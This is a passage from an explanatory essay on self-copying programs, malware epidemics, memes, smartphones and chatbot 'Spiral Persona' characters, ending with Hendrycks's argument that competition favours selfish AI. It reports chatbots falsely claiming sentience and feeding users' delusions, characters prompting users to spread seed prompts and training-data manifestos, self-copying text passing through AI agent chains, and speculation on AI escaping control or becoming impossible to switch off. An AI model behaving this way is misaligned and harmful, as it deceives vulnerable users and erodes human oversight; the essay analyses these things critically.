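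Ray and Lenski's group both began with a program that could already copy itself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random ones. The team, most of them at Google, filled a soup with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, using a ten-instruction language adapted from Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. In each round, or epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite any part of itself, and split the result back into two. Programs also mutated at random at a low rate. Nothing scored the programs or rewarded them for copying.

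Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The team detected takeovers with a measure they called high-order entropy:

(information per byte, judged from byte frequencies alone) − (compressed size of the soup per byte).

In a random soup, both terms are about 8 bits because random data does not compress, so their difference is near zero. If every program were a copy of the same sequence of 64 different bytes, the first term would be 6 bits and the second would be close to zero. A sharp rise in the difference therefore indicates that copies have filled the soup.

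As a second check, the researchers gave every byte in the starting soup a unique label that was copied along with it. Without a takeover, the number of different labels fell gradually from about 8 million to 3 million, but during a takeover it collapsed and a few labels came to dominate. In one run, they traced the first self-copier to a single program at about epoch 2,355.

Takeovers by copiers were about as frequent without background mutation. Copiers also seemed to be rare at the start, since only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs. The team concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

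Members of the same Google group have since revised that conclusion. The 2024 measure detected a self-copying program only after it had spread, so Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a direct test. The test runs a program next to random noise, then runs the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and continues for five generations. It then repeats the whole process and checks whether most of the original bytes keep reappearing in the same places. The researchers then compared the soup with generating random programs.

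| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average, before finding a self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup's programs wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, counting the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

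The value 64 helps because it can set a program's reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. Choosing such proportions builds in some human knowledge, but the result is still evidence against the idea that interaction is an unusually good way to find copiers. John Koza had also found self-copying programs earlier by random search, in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

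A self-copying program needs interactions with other programs to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that assembled longer sequences out of fragments copied earlier, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over. This fits the distinction between a replicator's origin and its success. To succeed, a replicator needs a supply of material it can turn into copies, which in the soup was the other programs.

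How easily copying begins also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest copier the 2024 team could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself. The team then changed the language so that a copier needed only 25 bytes, but still none arose after billions of executions. When the researchers planted a copier in either version, its descendants often filled the soup.

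### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes usually damage programs, but large language models can make changes that are more likely to work. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used one to modify programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and the last one still running wins. A warrior can write a halting instruction where an opponent is about to run, or copy itself around memory to become harder to eliminate.

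The researchers gave the model, GPT-4.1 mini, an existing warrior and told it to improve the code. A search program tested the new version in battle and kept the best warrior for each style of play, defined by how many processes a warrior started and how much memory it covered. In the first experiment, the researchers ran this search separately against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 283 of the 294, but each was a narrow specialist that beat or tied only 28% on average. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7%.

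A second experiment added each round's winner to the list of opponents for the next round. Warriors improved against human-written opponents they had not met during evolution, and one beat 80% of them. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave similarly, though their code remained different.

This is controlled breeding, with a language model making skilled edits to the programs. The researchers scored warriors on staying alive while opponents died, and their search program chose which ones to keep. Some warriors copied themselves during a battle, but those copies did not become the parents of the next generation. The language model edited the warriors and did not reproduce itself.

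### Sealed, and levelling off

Ray kept evolution inside a virtual machine because self-copying programs that mutated in a real computer's own code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs were only data to the computer that ran them. He also doubted that real machine code could evolve much, because almost any random change to it produces a program that doesn't work. He called such code "brittle" and thought the same problem kept computer viruses from evolving.

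Programs in the researchers' languages tolerate random changes much better. In the 2024 soup, more than 240 of the 256 possible byte values do nothing when they run, so a random change often replaces one byte that does nothing with another. Avida's ancestor needed only 15 of its 50 instructions to copy itself efficiently, and the rest were filler. Many mutations in Avida were still harmful, but enough others left programs working for selection to proceed.

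One experiment weakens the claim that evolution needs a purpose-built language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and saw successive generations of self-copiers replace one another. However, the code ran in an emulator that redirected any out-of-range memory address back into the programs' own 32 bytes, which prevented many crashes. Language models may further reduce the need for a purpose-built language, since Kumar and colleagues expect the models' prior knowledge to greatly speed up search where most mutations break a program. But their own programs, called warriors, run only in a simulator, in a language that ordinary computers don't execute.

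Evolution in these systems has also tended to level off. In Ray's long runs, programs stayed about 80 instructions long while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions or more. Their length then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800, with no lasting trend up or down afterward. Even when he gave large programs extra processor time, their length usually stopped growing in the upper hundreds, though in one run it passed 23,000.

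Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. At Tierra's copying error rates, a program of 1,000 instructions would copy without error only 37% to 67% of the time. Ray suspected that the programs had become too long to reproduce accurately, which is the problem Eigen's error threshold describes.

Avida had a different limit, because a program that performed all nine operations had no further rewards to gain. In Core War, behaviour changed less with each round, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of a growing list. Ray thought that adapting to other organisms drives diversity more than adapting to the physical surroundings does, and the surroundings in all these systems are very simple.

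More computing power alone has not stopped these systems from levelling off. Ray's longest run was 2.86 billion instructions. One of the 2024 set-ups, in which Forth programs shared a single long memory, ran about 3 billion instructions a second, yet its self-copying programs still tended to remain broadly similar once established. Nobody has shown that levelling off is unavoidable, and these simulated worlds are small, but none has produced anything like the continuing growth in complexity seen in living things.

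The programs also could not enlarge their worlds. People supplied the memory and processor time and set the rules for sharing them. In Tierra, Ray could favour small or large programs by changing how processing time depended on length. A program that copied itself faster took up more of Tierra's memory, but it could not obtain more memory from the host computer or move to another machine. The experiments used some electricity and computing time, and people could end any of them by stopping one program.

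## Computer viruses and worms on open networks

Ray could end any of his experiments by stopping one program, but nobody can stop a computer virus that way, because its copies run on machines that belong to other people. Malware, which is software that acts against the wishes of a computer's owner, includes the only self-copying programs with a long history outside laboratories. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) dates Brain, the first virus to circulate in the wild, to 1986.

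Smith sorts malware by how it spreads. A virus inserts itself into files or disks and spreads when people share them. A worm sends copies of itself across networks without any user action. A Trojan horse is disguised as something harmless and doesn't copy itself, so it spreads only when one person distributes it and another opens it.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes before someone removes it. It is the fitness of an infection, and whether an outbreak grows or dies out depends mostly on whether *R* is above 1.

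White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, reached the same threshold at IBM by comparing two rates: how often an infected machine infects another, and how often someone finds and cleans an infected machine. Suppose an infected computer passes a virus on once every 10 days. If owners take 15 days on average to notice and remove it, *R* is 15/10, or 1.5. If they take 8 days, *R* is 0.8. Starting from 100 infected machines, the number of new infections in each round is:

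| Round | *R* = 1.5 | *R* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 80 |
| 2 | 225 | 64 |
| 5 | 759 | 33 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 11 |

The slower outbreak infects about 500 machines in all, including the original 100, and then disappears. Owners can therefore end an epidemic by cleaning their machines twice as fast, without catching every copy.

Even when *R* is above 1, an outbreak can die out by chance. If it starts from a single machine and the two rates stay constant, the probability of this is 1/*R*, or two in three when *R* is 1.5. Growth also slows as clean machines become scarce. In one of the IBM simulations, the infection rate was five times the removal rate. If any machine can infect any other, an outbreak with these rates levels off when 80% of machines are infected, because only one attempt in five then reaches a clean machine.

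The IBM group also tracked virus incidents for six years among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Thousands of DOS viruses existed by 1995, but fewer than 10% had turned up in a real incident, and ten caused more than two-thirds of the incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. Even the successful ones took months or years to become common, because people mostly swapped disks within small groups.

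Changes in computers affected the worldwide spread of viruses more than antivirus software did. The Brain virus spread through floppy disks that people used to start their computers. When PCs began to start from built-in hard disks, Brain lost most of its opportunities to spread and nearly vanished.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm, which spread without anyone sharing a disk, began to infect servers running a Microsoft database program shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak from traffic arriving at monitored blocks of internet addresses, including one unused network. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red, a large worm outbreak of 2001.

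Researchers logged 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer in the first half hour and regard that count as a minimum. If infections had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, one would have become 75,000 in about 2 minutes 20 seconds. Slammer took longer, reaching 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, because its copies filled the network connections and slowed one another's spread.

Slammer's outbreak ended because few vulnerable machines remained. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer could infect only servers that lacked a fix Microsoft had released months earlier, which limited the number of vulnerable machines from the start.

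The Slammer worm contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that data-entry terminals also failed at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Slammer's copies used up network capacity that airlines and banks also needed. Gillings and colleagues wrote that digital replicators compete only for reproduction, which may be true of posts on a social network but was not true of Slammer.

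The Slammer worm spread without evolving because its copies were identical. Its author made a programming mistake that kept each copy from ever trying to infect large parts of the internet, and every new copy inherited the mistake. A population with enough variety might have lost the mistake over time.

Smith cites Symantec figures that attribute 87% of malware infections in 2013 to Trojans, 9% to viruses and 4% to worms. He warns that infections are very hard to count. He also called massive worm epidemics a thing of the past, but the WannaCry worm spread around the world in 2017. Still, the figures suggest that most malware by 2013 was not copying itself. Criminals distributed it to steal passwords, hold files for ransom or assemble networks of hijacked machines, and they kept sending out the programs that made them money.

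### Disguises, new versions and accidents

People who say that malware evolves may be describing any of several processes, and selection has a different role in each.

Some viruses alter their own code whenever they copy themselves, which makes them hard for antivirus software to recognize. Fred Cohen, an early theorist of computer viruses, called this evolution. By his definition, which *Metamorphism* (2026) restates, a virus evolves into another program if, on some machine, a chain of copies leads from one to the other. The definition doesn't include fitness. According to *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), the designers of such viruses put in the code that makes them mutate.

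This self-disguise meets only some of Lewontin's conditions. The copies differ, and a scanner may catch some and miss others. But if every copy gets a new disguise, a copy that evades the scanner doesn't pass its appearance on to its offspring. Smith compares the changes to silent mutations, which change a gene's sequence without changing what it does. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, add that once defenders can recognize a virus by its behaviour, all its disguised copies are equally easy to detect.

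People write most new malware. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a count of more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, all written by people as far as they knew. Malware writers reuse code that worked and drop code that defenders have learned to block, so features pass from version to version and some last longer than others. This most resembles controlled breeding, with criminals choosing which features to keep. It can produce formidable programs, but most of the ingenuity comes from the people who write them.

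Smith describes the longer history of malware as succession, the ecologist's term for one community of species replacing another as conditions change. Viruses carried on floppy disks gave way to macro viruses, which lived in the small programs (macros) attached to office documents. Worms and then Trojans followed. Succession doesn't require species to evolve, and a worm need not descend from the virus it replaces.

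Accidental changes that copies inherit are much rarer, but antivirus researchers have recorded many. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, explains how macro viruses lost some of their macros. A virus made of three macros might copy all of them when a user opened a document, but only two when the user saved it under a new name. If those two could still spread, they formed a new, smaller virus. Muttik also describes viruses "mating" when they met on one computer. Many viruses copied macros by name, so a virus could pick up another's macro of the same name and copy it from then on. Some picked up macros from a Microsoft tool meant to remove a virus.

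Chess reports in *Mushy Mutating Macros* that simple corruption during copying produced virtually all of the more than 70 known variants of a macro virus called NPAD. Roughly half of NPAD's 100 lines rarely ran, so damage there didn't stop it from spreading. These cases are hard to reconcile with Smith's statement that people designed every new variant found so far. Chess and Muttik are more reliable on this point because they describe the specific errors that produced the variants.

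Viruses and worms can also combine by accident. A virus that infects program files may reach a computer that already has a worm, infect the worm's own program file, and then spread with the worm to other machines. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) reported that the Romanian security company Bitdefender had found 40,000 such combinations in a sample of 10 million files, and that most were probably accidental.

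The 40,000 hybrid files were 0.4% of the sample, but this is weak evidence about how often viruses infect worms by accident. Botezatu doesn't describe how Bitdefender chose the files or identified the hybrids. The hybrids could come from 40,000 separate accidents, or from a few that the worms then copied many times. Only the second would show inheritance on a large scale. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) also notes that the company gave no evidence that a hybrid does more harm than the same virus and worm would separately on one computer.

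Malware shows both accidental variation and inheritance, but the evidence for selection is thinner. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a chance corruption of the CIH virus that could still copy itself and that most scanners missed, which would have been an advantage until the scanners were updated. None of these accounts traces a line of malware through a series of accidental improvements, as Lenski's group did with the programs in Avida. Macro viruses were the best candidates, but Smith finds that they were no longer a major source of new malware by 2006, after Microsoft made its software prompt users before running macros. Chess had never expected accidental evolution to matter as much as new viruses written on purpose.

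### Why random changes break ordinary programs

Chess compares machine code, the form in which a processor runs a program, to an eggshell, and macro code to a lump of clay. Viruses in machine code tend to be small, and they need nearly every byte. Changing one byte may turn an instruction into a different one or send the program to the wrong place in memory. On common processors, instructions also vary in length, so changing a single byte can make the processor misread the instructions after it.

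Accidental changes to a virus's code do not always stop it from spreading. The Frodo virus had a fault that occasionally corrupted part of its own code, but that part rarely ran, so the virus kept spreading.

Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that ordinary PC code tolerates a fraction of a percent of random changes. In languages built for digital evolution in sealed environments, several percent to tens of percent of changes leave a working program. The gap widens with each change. If 0.5% of changes are harmless, a program survives three random changes in a row about once in 8 million attempts, compared with about once in 37 if 30% are harmless. Lineages need harmless changes because a useful improvement often depends on several earlier changes that had no effect by themselves.

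Machine-code viruses could not easily evolve by accident. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so few variants appeared, and nearly all of those could no longer spread.

### Boudry's argument from the record

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that computer viruses are the closest existing analogue to AI systems that reproduce with nobody in control. A new virus may gain a temporary lead, and some are built to change their own code, but defenders adapt long before every computer is infected. This contest has run for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, which Boudry finds reassuring. He expects a similar lasting arms race with AI that escapes control, in which well-behaved AI systems help to hunt down the others.

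He thinks AI will probably escape at some point, would ban self-replicating agents, and accepts that imperfect attempts to remove escaped AI favour whatever survives them. He also allows for one exception, a rogue AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond, but considers it very implausible.

Earlier alarms support Boudry's view. In 1992, news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe the disks of hundreds of thousands or millions of computers on 6 March. White and colleagues estimated that about as many disks would fail that day from ordinary hardware faults as from the virus. Five years later, Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, described a battle "far from won" in which the antidotes were nonetheless "controlling the field". Boudry describes the contest today in much the same way.

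Slammer fits his conclusion better than his explanation, because defenders did not catch up in time. The damage stayed limited because the worm carried nothing destructive and the weakness it exploited was not very widespread. Moore and colleagues thought that a worm with a harmful payload, or one that exploited a more common weakness, would probably have had far more severe effects. The record is therefore partly due to luck and to the choices of malware writers, many of whom need their victims' computers to keep working.

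A more basic objection is that malware has never been able to adapt by itself, a point Iliopoulos and colleagues made years before Boudry wrote. In the malware they surveyed, each new copy did the same things as its ancestor, apart from rare accidents, and a person had to write any genuinely new ability. Defenders have thus been competing with other people, who work at human speed and can be arrested or lose interest. Four decades of that contest are weak evidence of how defenders would do against software whose copies acquired useful new abilities and passed them on.

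The objection weakens Boudry's analogy but does not show that adaptive software would win. Iliopoulos and colleagues predicted that defences based on recognizing behaviour would quickly become ineffective against malware that evolved. But they also thought evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology, and that even a changeable program might keep a common feature that defenders could detect. In 2011 they knew of a few failed attempts to build such malware and no successful ones.

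## Posts, apps and chatbot characters that spread by using people

A rumour or an alarming headline relies on people to spread it, much as a computer virus relies on other people's machines. Computers now make the copies of a post, but it usually spreads because readers decide to share it. Some writers have concluded that such content lives on human attention as a parasite lives on its host. Others have since described smartphones and the characters that chatbots play as parasites too.

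### Ideas as replicators

Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, proposed that human culture has its own replicator, a unit of imitation he called the meme. His examples included tunes, catchphrases, clothing fashions and ways of making pots. He also described the New Zealand saddleback, a bird whose young males learn songs from their neighbours rather than inheriting them from their fathers. Occasionally a bird gets a song wrong, and younger birds copy the new version accurately. Aunger, who has written two books on memes, notes that Dawkins wanted to show that Darwinian replication is not confined to genes, and did not mean to found a field of research.

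The comparison with parasites comes from the same chapter. Dawkins quoted a colleague, N. K. Humphrey, who had told him that by planting an idea "you literally parasitize my brain", much as a virus takes over a cell's copying machinery. Dawkins added that a brain can attend to only one or a few things at once, so an idea that holds someone's attention does so at the expense of others.

Humphrey's remark describes how an idea gets copied, not whether the person who carries it is worse off. Someone who learns to boil dirty water before drinking it also carries a meme, and may live longer because of it.

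Critics have doubted that memes are replicators, and Dawkins himself raised some of the difficulties, such as whether a symphony is one meme or many. His answer was that a meme is any stretch that people copy accurately enough for selection to act on, such as a phrase of Beethoven's Ninth that a radio station uses as its call sign. *Cognition spaces* (2026), which models memes spreading among people and language models, treats a phrase, a story frame or a pattern of instructions as a variant, and measures how close two variants are by their wording or meaning. This lets researchers count memes, but they still have to decide where one variant ends and the next begins.

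Accurate copying is a harder problem. Dawkins admitted to being "on shaky ground" here, because scientists usually change an idea a little when they pass it on. If each retelling had a 90% chance of leaving a story intact, only about 12% of versions would be intact after 20 retellings. Forwarding a post copies it exactly, but new versions then have to come from editing.

The most important objection for digital things is that human choice may explain all the copying, as when a company copies a spreadsheet because its accountants need it. In *Temes*, the British psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) reports that Richerson and Boyd, who study how cultures evolve, flatly deny that cultural variants are replicators. She answers the other objections by saying that some memes do come in distinct units and some do form lines of descent. Both answers seem right, which would mean that each case needs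 its own evidence.

### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore goes further than Dawkins. In her account, genes built animals that carried them, and one of those animals learned to imitate, which gave rise to memes. People then built machines that copy information, and she thinks a third replicator is emerging from them, as memes emerged from human brains. She proposed the idea in a 2008 lecture (Blackmore, *Tremes*), and first called the new replicators temes and later tremes. In the discussion that the National Humanities Center (2010) published with her essay, she defined a teme as "information copied, varied and selected by machine", and specified that humans do not count as machines.

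That definition answers the objection about human choice only if something meets it. In 2010, Blackmore pointed to programs that recombined old texts into new poems and to search engines that assembled a new set of pages for each request. But she conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting, and told one reader that he was "still the one wanting and choosing the information". *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a blog post by a former meme enthusiast, dismissed an earlier version of her argument as handwaving.

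She later became more confident. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, a report of one of her talks, describes copying, varying and selecting without humans as "now a reality" and gives the example of software that varies and selects advertisements. But people are still part of that process, because advertisers pay for it, and software that chooses advertisements by how many clicks they attract depends on the people who click.

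Still, people who click on an advertisement aren't deciding what future advertisements should be like. Bees have shaped the colours of flowers by visiting some more than others, without intending to. People can likewise be part of the process without controlling the outcome. Blackmore's examples show how selection can work through human reactions that nobody intended as choices, though they don't show that machines evolve information by themselves.

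### When a spreading thing is a parasite

This might matter because, as Blackmore argues in *Gene and Meme*, replicators get copied whenever they can, whatever the consequences for anything else. Blackmore is answering the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of who benefits from copying.

Suppose that each share of a post puts it in front of 15 people. A careful health warning persuades 6% of them to share it, and an exaggerated version persuades 10%. Each share of the careful version therefore leads to 0.9 further shares, and each share of the exaggerated one to 1.5. If both start with 100 shares, the tenth round brings about 35 shares of the careful version and about 5,800 of the exaggerated one. With the same sharing rates, the exaggerated version would spread just as far whether it scared readers away from a treatment they needed or prompted them to have a useful check-up.

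A post would be a parasite only if it harmed readers and the harmful feature was also what got it shared. If the exaggeration did harm readers, this post would qualify, because correcting the exaggeration would produce the careful version, which dies out.

### Smartphones

Rachael Brown, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, have made the most developed case that an everyday device is a parasite. Their 2025 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* addresses a debate about whether a phone that stores your appointments and guides you home is literally part of your mind. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, Brown and Brooks instead call phones "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects what the companies that made the phone and its software want.

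*Your smartphone is a parasite, according to evolution*, a popular article by Brown and Brooks, treats every human on Earth with a wifi signal as a host. The host loses time, attention and personal information, while technology companies and their advertisers gain. In *Smartphones*, a statement from her university, ANU, Brown said more cautiously that users and phones resemble hosts and parasites "at least some of the time". That claim is easier to defend, since phones may keep some people awake until three but give others directions to a hospital.

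A relationship that benefits both sides can turn parasitic when one side gains by taking more than it gives and the other can't stop it. Cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger ones on coral reefs, sometimes bite their clients' skin mucus instead. The larger fish feel the bite and can chase the cleaner away or go to another. Brown argues that phone users are weak at both detecting exploitation and responding to it. Much of it is hidden from them. They have also handed over tasks such as remembering and navigating, so they lose something by putting the phone down. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, she adds that the lack of friction that makes phones so useful can also be exploited.

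Brown and Brooks conclude in *The six-legged smart phone* that individual choice can't reliably restore the balance, because companies know far more about users than users know about companies. They favour collective measures such as Australia's ban on social media for under-age users, limits on addictive features, and restrictions on collecting and selling personal data.

Another reason to prefer collective measures is that a test for parasitism can give opposite answers depending on whether one person does without the thing or everybody does. Someone who gives up a messaging app while all her friends keep it may lose touch with them, so by that comparison the app benefits her. If nobody had the app, the friends might telephone or meet, and all of them might be happier. The difference could be large for a smartphone, which banks and employers increasingly expect people to own.

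The argument shows how users could lose, but not how many do or by how much. Hours of use don't measure this, because people also spend hours on things they are glad to have done, and an hour on a phone may replace an hour of television as easily as an hour of sleep. The best evidence would come from comparing people who give up a phone or an app with similar people who keep it, but even that would measure only what happens when a few people leave.

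The case that phones evolve is weaker. Companies copy a phone's design and software, and one model's features carry over to the next. This resembles Blackmore's example of a car factory, where nobody copies a car from another car, but the factory makes more from the same template if a model proves popular. Phones multiply because people buy them and companies build them, and buyers mostly see what they are getting. The time a phone takes from its owner after the sale brings in advertising money, which may pay for the next version, but the company's profit is not a copy of the phone.

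Calling the phone as a whole a "parasite" mostly renames the business model of profiting from users' attention. The complaint may still be right, but the remedies Brown and Brooks propose would follow just as well from saying that companies exploit their customers. The word is more useful for describing particular features. If an endless feed keeps people scrolling longer than they meant to, companies that measure scrolling will keep it and their competitors will copy it, even if no designer set out to harm anyone. The feature then spreads because it takes more of users' time than they meant to give, and a firm that dropped it out of conscience would lose ground to those that kept it.

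### Chatbot characters that users passed on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post by Adele Lopez (2025) on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes chatbot users who believed that their AI had "awakened" as a particular character. The characters had names, claimed to be aware, and kept bringing up spirals and recursion, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas. Many users began to post online on their character's behalf, and eventually let the chatbot write nearly everything. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April. Most cases began with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and she suspects that an update OpenAI made in late March caused the surge.

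Some of the text that users posted could call up the same sort of character elsewhere. Lopez distinguishes two forms of it:

- Seeds are short prompts that make a chatbot adopt a character of this kind. She tried a few on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-5, and about half worked.
- Spores are longer collections of text that define one particular character, so that a user can restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model.

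Users also posted long manifestos, many with the stated aim of getting into the training data of future models. Sydney, the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose instructions leaked in early 2023, may have spread in a similar way. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) uses 4,536 fables from 12 models to trace how that character passes from one language model to another. Each model wrote some fables with the leaked instructions and others without them.

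Lopez gathered her cases by hand, reading through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, and avoided AI tools in case they distorted the results. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Even 20,000 would be about one in 9,500 of the 190 million people who, by her figure, used ChatGPT every day. Her method missed people who talked to such a character but never posted, so it makes the characters look better at spreading than they were.

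### Copied, or invented again

These characters reproduce only if new ones descend from earlier ones. If a hundred people have similar characters, they might have picked them up from each other's posts, or the same model might have produced a similar character a hundred times without any copying.

Lopez's evidence is mixed on whether the behaviour needs a seed. In the few transcripts she had found by 2025, users had often started with one. But in an update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), she wrote that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and that GPT-4o needed no seed to start talking about spirals. She also estimated that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds, founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights.

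The reproduction number that describes computer viruses shows what this implies. If each case leads on average to *R* others and *R* is below 1, then every spontaneous case produces

1 / (1 − *R*)

cases in all, counting itself. At an *R* of 0.2, 100 spontaneous cases would grow to only 125, and the whole phenomenon would fade once the model that kept producing them disappeared. At an *R* above 1, it would carry on without that model. Nobody has measured *R* for these characters.

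Later events suggest the number is low. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days after users campaigned for it. Even so, Lopez found that about half of the accounts she had been tracking stopped posting about spirals. Some users would have lost interest anyway, and she had no comparison group. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety also had the impression that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Both observations are weak evidence, but posts would not be expected to fall like this in a growing epidemic.

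In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) asked what parasitologists would predict about such characters. He argued that the parasite is the pattern of text that gets copied, and that the character is only a symptom of it. A character's apparent kindness is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is harmless, because a friendly character may be what persuades a user to spread the text. Douglas compared these patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise by themselves and then make other proteins misfold. The comparison allows for characters that arise spontaneously as well as ones that are copied.

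He predicted that if selection was strong, different versions of the characters would specialize, some keeping a long relationship with one user and others spreading fast but not lasting. Some would also spread to people with no interest in mysticism. If the characters still all looked alike in late 2026, he said, that would be evidence against strong selection. One reader replied that no Darwinian process was at work, because training had produced the behaviour and nothing was reproducing with errors.

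That reply is too sweeping, at least for the text. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports a sealed test in which self-copying text was passed along chains of 20 AI agents. Only one file carried over from each agent to the next, so the text survived only if an agent wrote it into that file. All four texts tested reached the end of a chain. The agents usually copied them word for word, but some changes persisted. In one, "Execute immediately" became a milder instruction that applied only if a program was missing. The researchers call the set-up very artificial, and surviving changes need not be improvements. But the test shows that agents can pass on altered text with no person choosing what to copy.

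On Reddit, people copied the seeds. Users and their chatbots also rewrote them, and any change carried over when somebody pasted the new version. Which seeds spread depended on what users chose to post, and the characters influenced those choices by asking users to post seeds. This comes closer to uncontrolled selection than a smartphone does, though Lopez didn't trace any seed through successive versions to see whether later ones spread better.

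### What users lost

Lopez calls a character a parasite only if it harms its user, so her label isn't evidence of harm. She thought most characters were harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but she also found cases that seemed benign and said the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. When readers asked for data, she accepted that she might not have demonstrated the harm and said she hoped to do more research. Others objected that users who sincerely wanted to help a fellow being were misguided altruists, and that a parasite's hosts don't usually volunteer. Lopez answered that a user's consent doesn't affect whether the character behaves as a parasite. She is right under the ecological definition, since a willing host can still be harmed.

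*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about harm. It analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had damaged their mental health. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. These people plainly suffered, and the chatbots kept encouraging the ideas involved. But many of the 19 came from a support group, and others from news stories, so the figures can't show how common such harm is. They also can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

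Even so, comparing these characters to parasites helps explain user behavior that a business model doesn't. A company may profit when a chatbot flatters its users and keeps them talking, and that would account for much of what happened inside ChatGPT. But it doesn't explain why a user would move a character from ChatGPT to a competitor's chatbot, or post a seed for strangers to try on whichever model they like, since OpenAI earns nothing from either.

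## Commercial AI models selected by developers and buyers

The chatbot characters that users shared ran on models built by companies, and those companies choose which models to train, sell and withdraw. This resembles selective breeding, in which people choose what reproduces. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that it will come to resemble natural selection. He thinks companies and militaries compete so intensely that competition will determine which AI systems spread, regardless of what anyone intends, and that the most successful systems will be selfish.

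### Hendrycks's argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks takes Lewontin's three conditions and claims that AI development will meet each of them.

Selection requires variation among AI systems. Hendrycks thinks many systems will probably improve side by side, because an army, a retailer and a private person want different things and will each adapt a general model to their needs. A varied group of systems also tends to make better decisions than one system alone. Some writers instead imagine a single system that leaps ahead almost overnight.

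He sets a low bar for inheritance, which he calls retention. A new system only has to copy, learn from or be influenced by an earlier one. Even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because engineers reuse designs, datasets and training methods that worked before. This only partly answers Rainey's point that today's models improve without reproducing. If a company replaces each model with the next, each generation has only one member, so there are no variants to select among. The industry as a whole does have a population, since companies imitate their competitors' successful models.

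The last condition is that some systems spread more than others, which Hendrycks illustrates with web browsers. Users moved to Google's Chrome for features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. AI models can likewise spread by being accurate and cheap, but less welcome traits might also help them. A model might only seem useful, for instance because its answers match what people already believe. A firm might rely on it so heavily in daily work that nobody wants to switch it off. It might also gain money and influence, which would help it do its job and attract more users.

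Hendrycks expects competition to keep buyers from refusing such models. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to do better and other firms will copy it. Hendrycks also imagines military commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons and a 100% chance of losing the war without them, and he thinks they may accept the risk.

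The remaining premise is that selection favours selfishness. Hendrycks accepts that animals often help one another, but he argues that the usual reasons for it don't extend to relations between AI and people. Animals return favours, but people would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives. A gene for doing so spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

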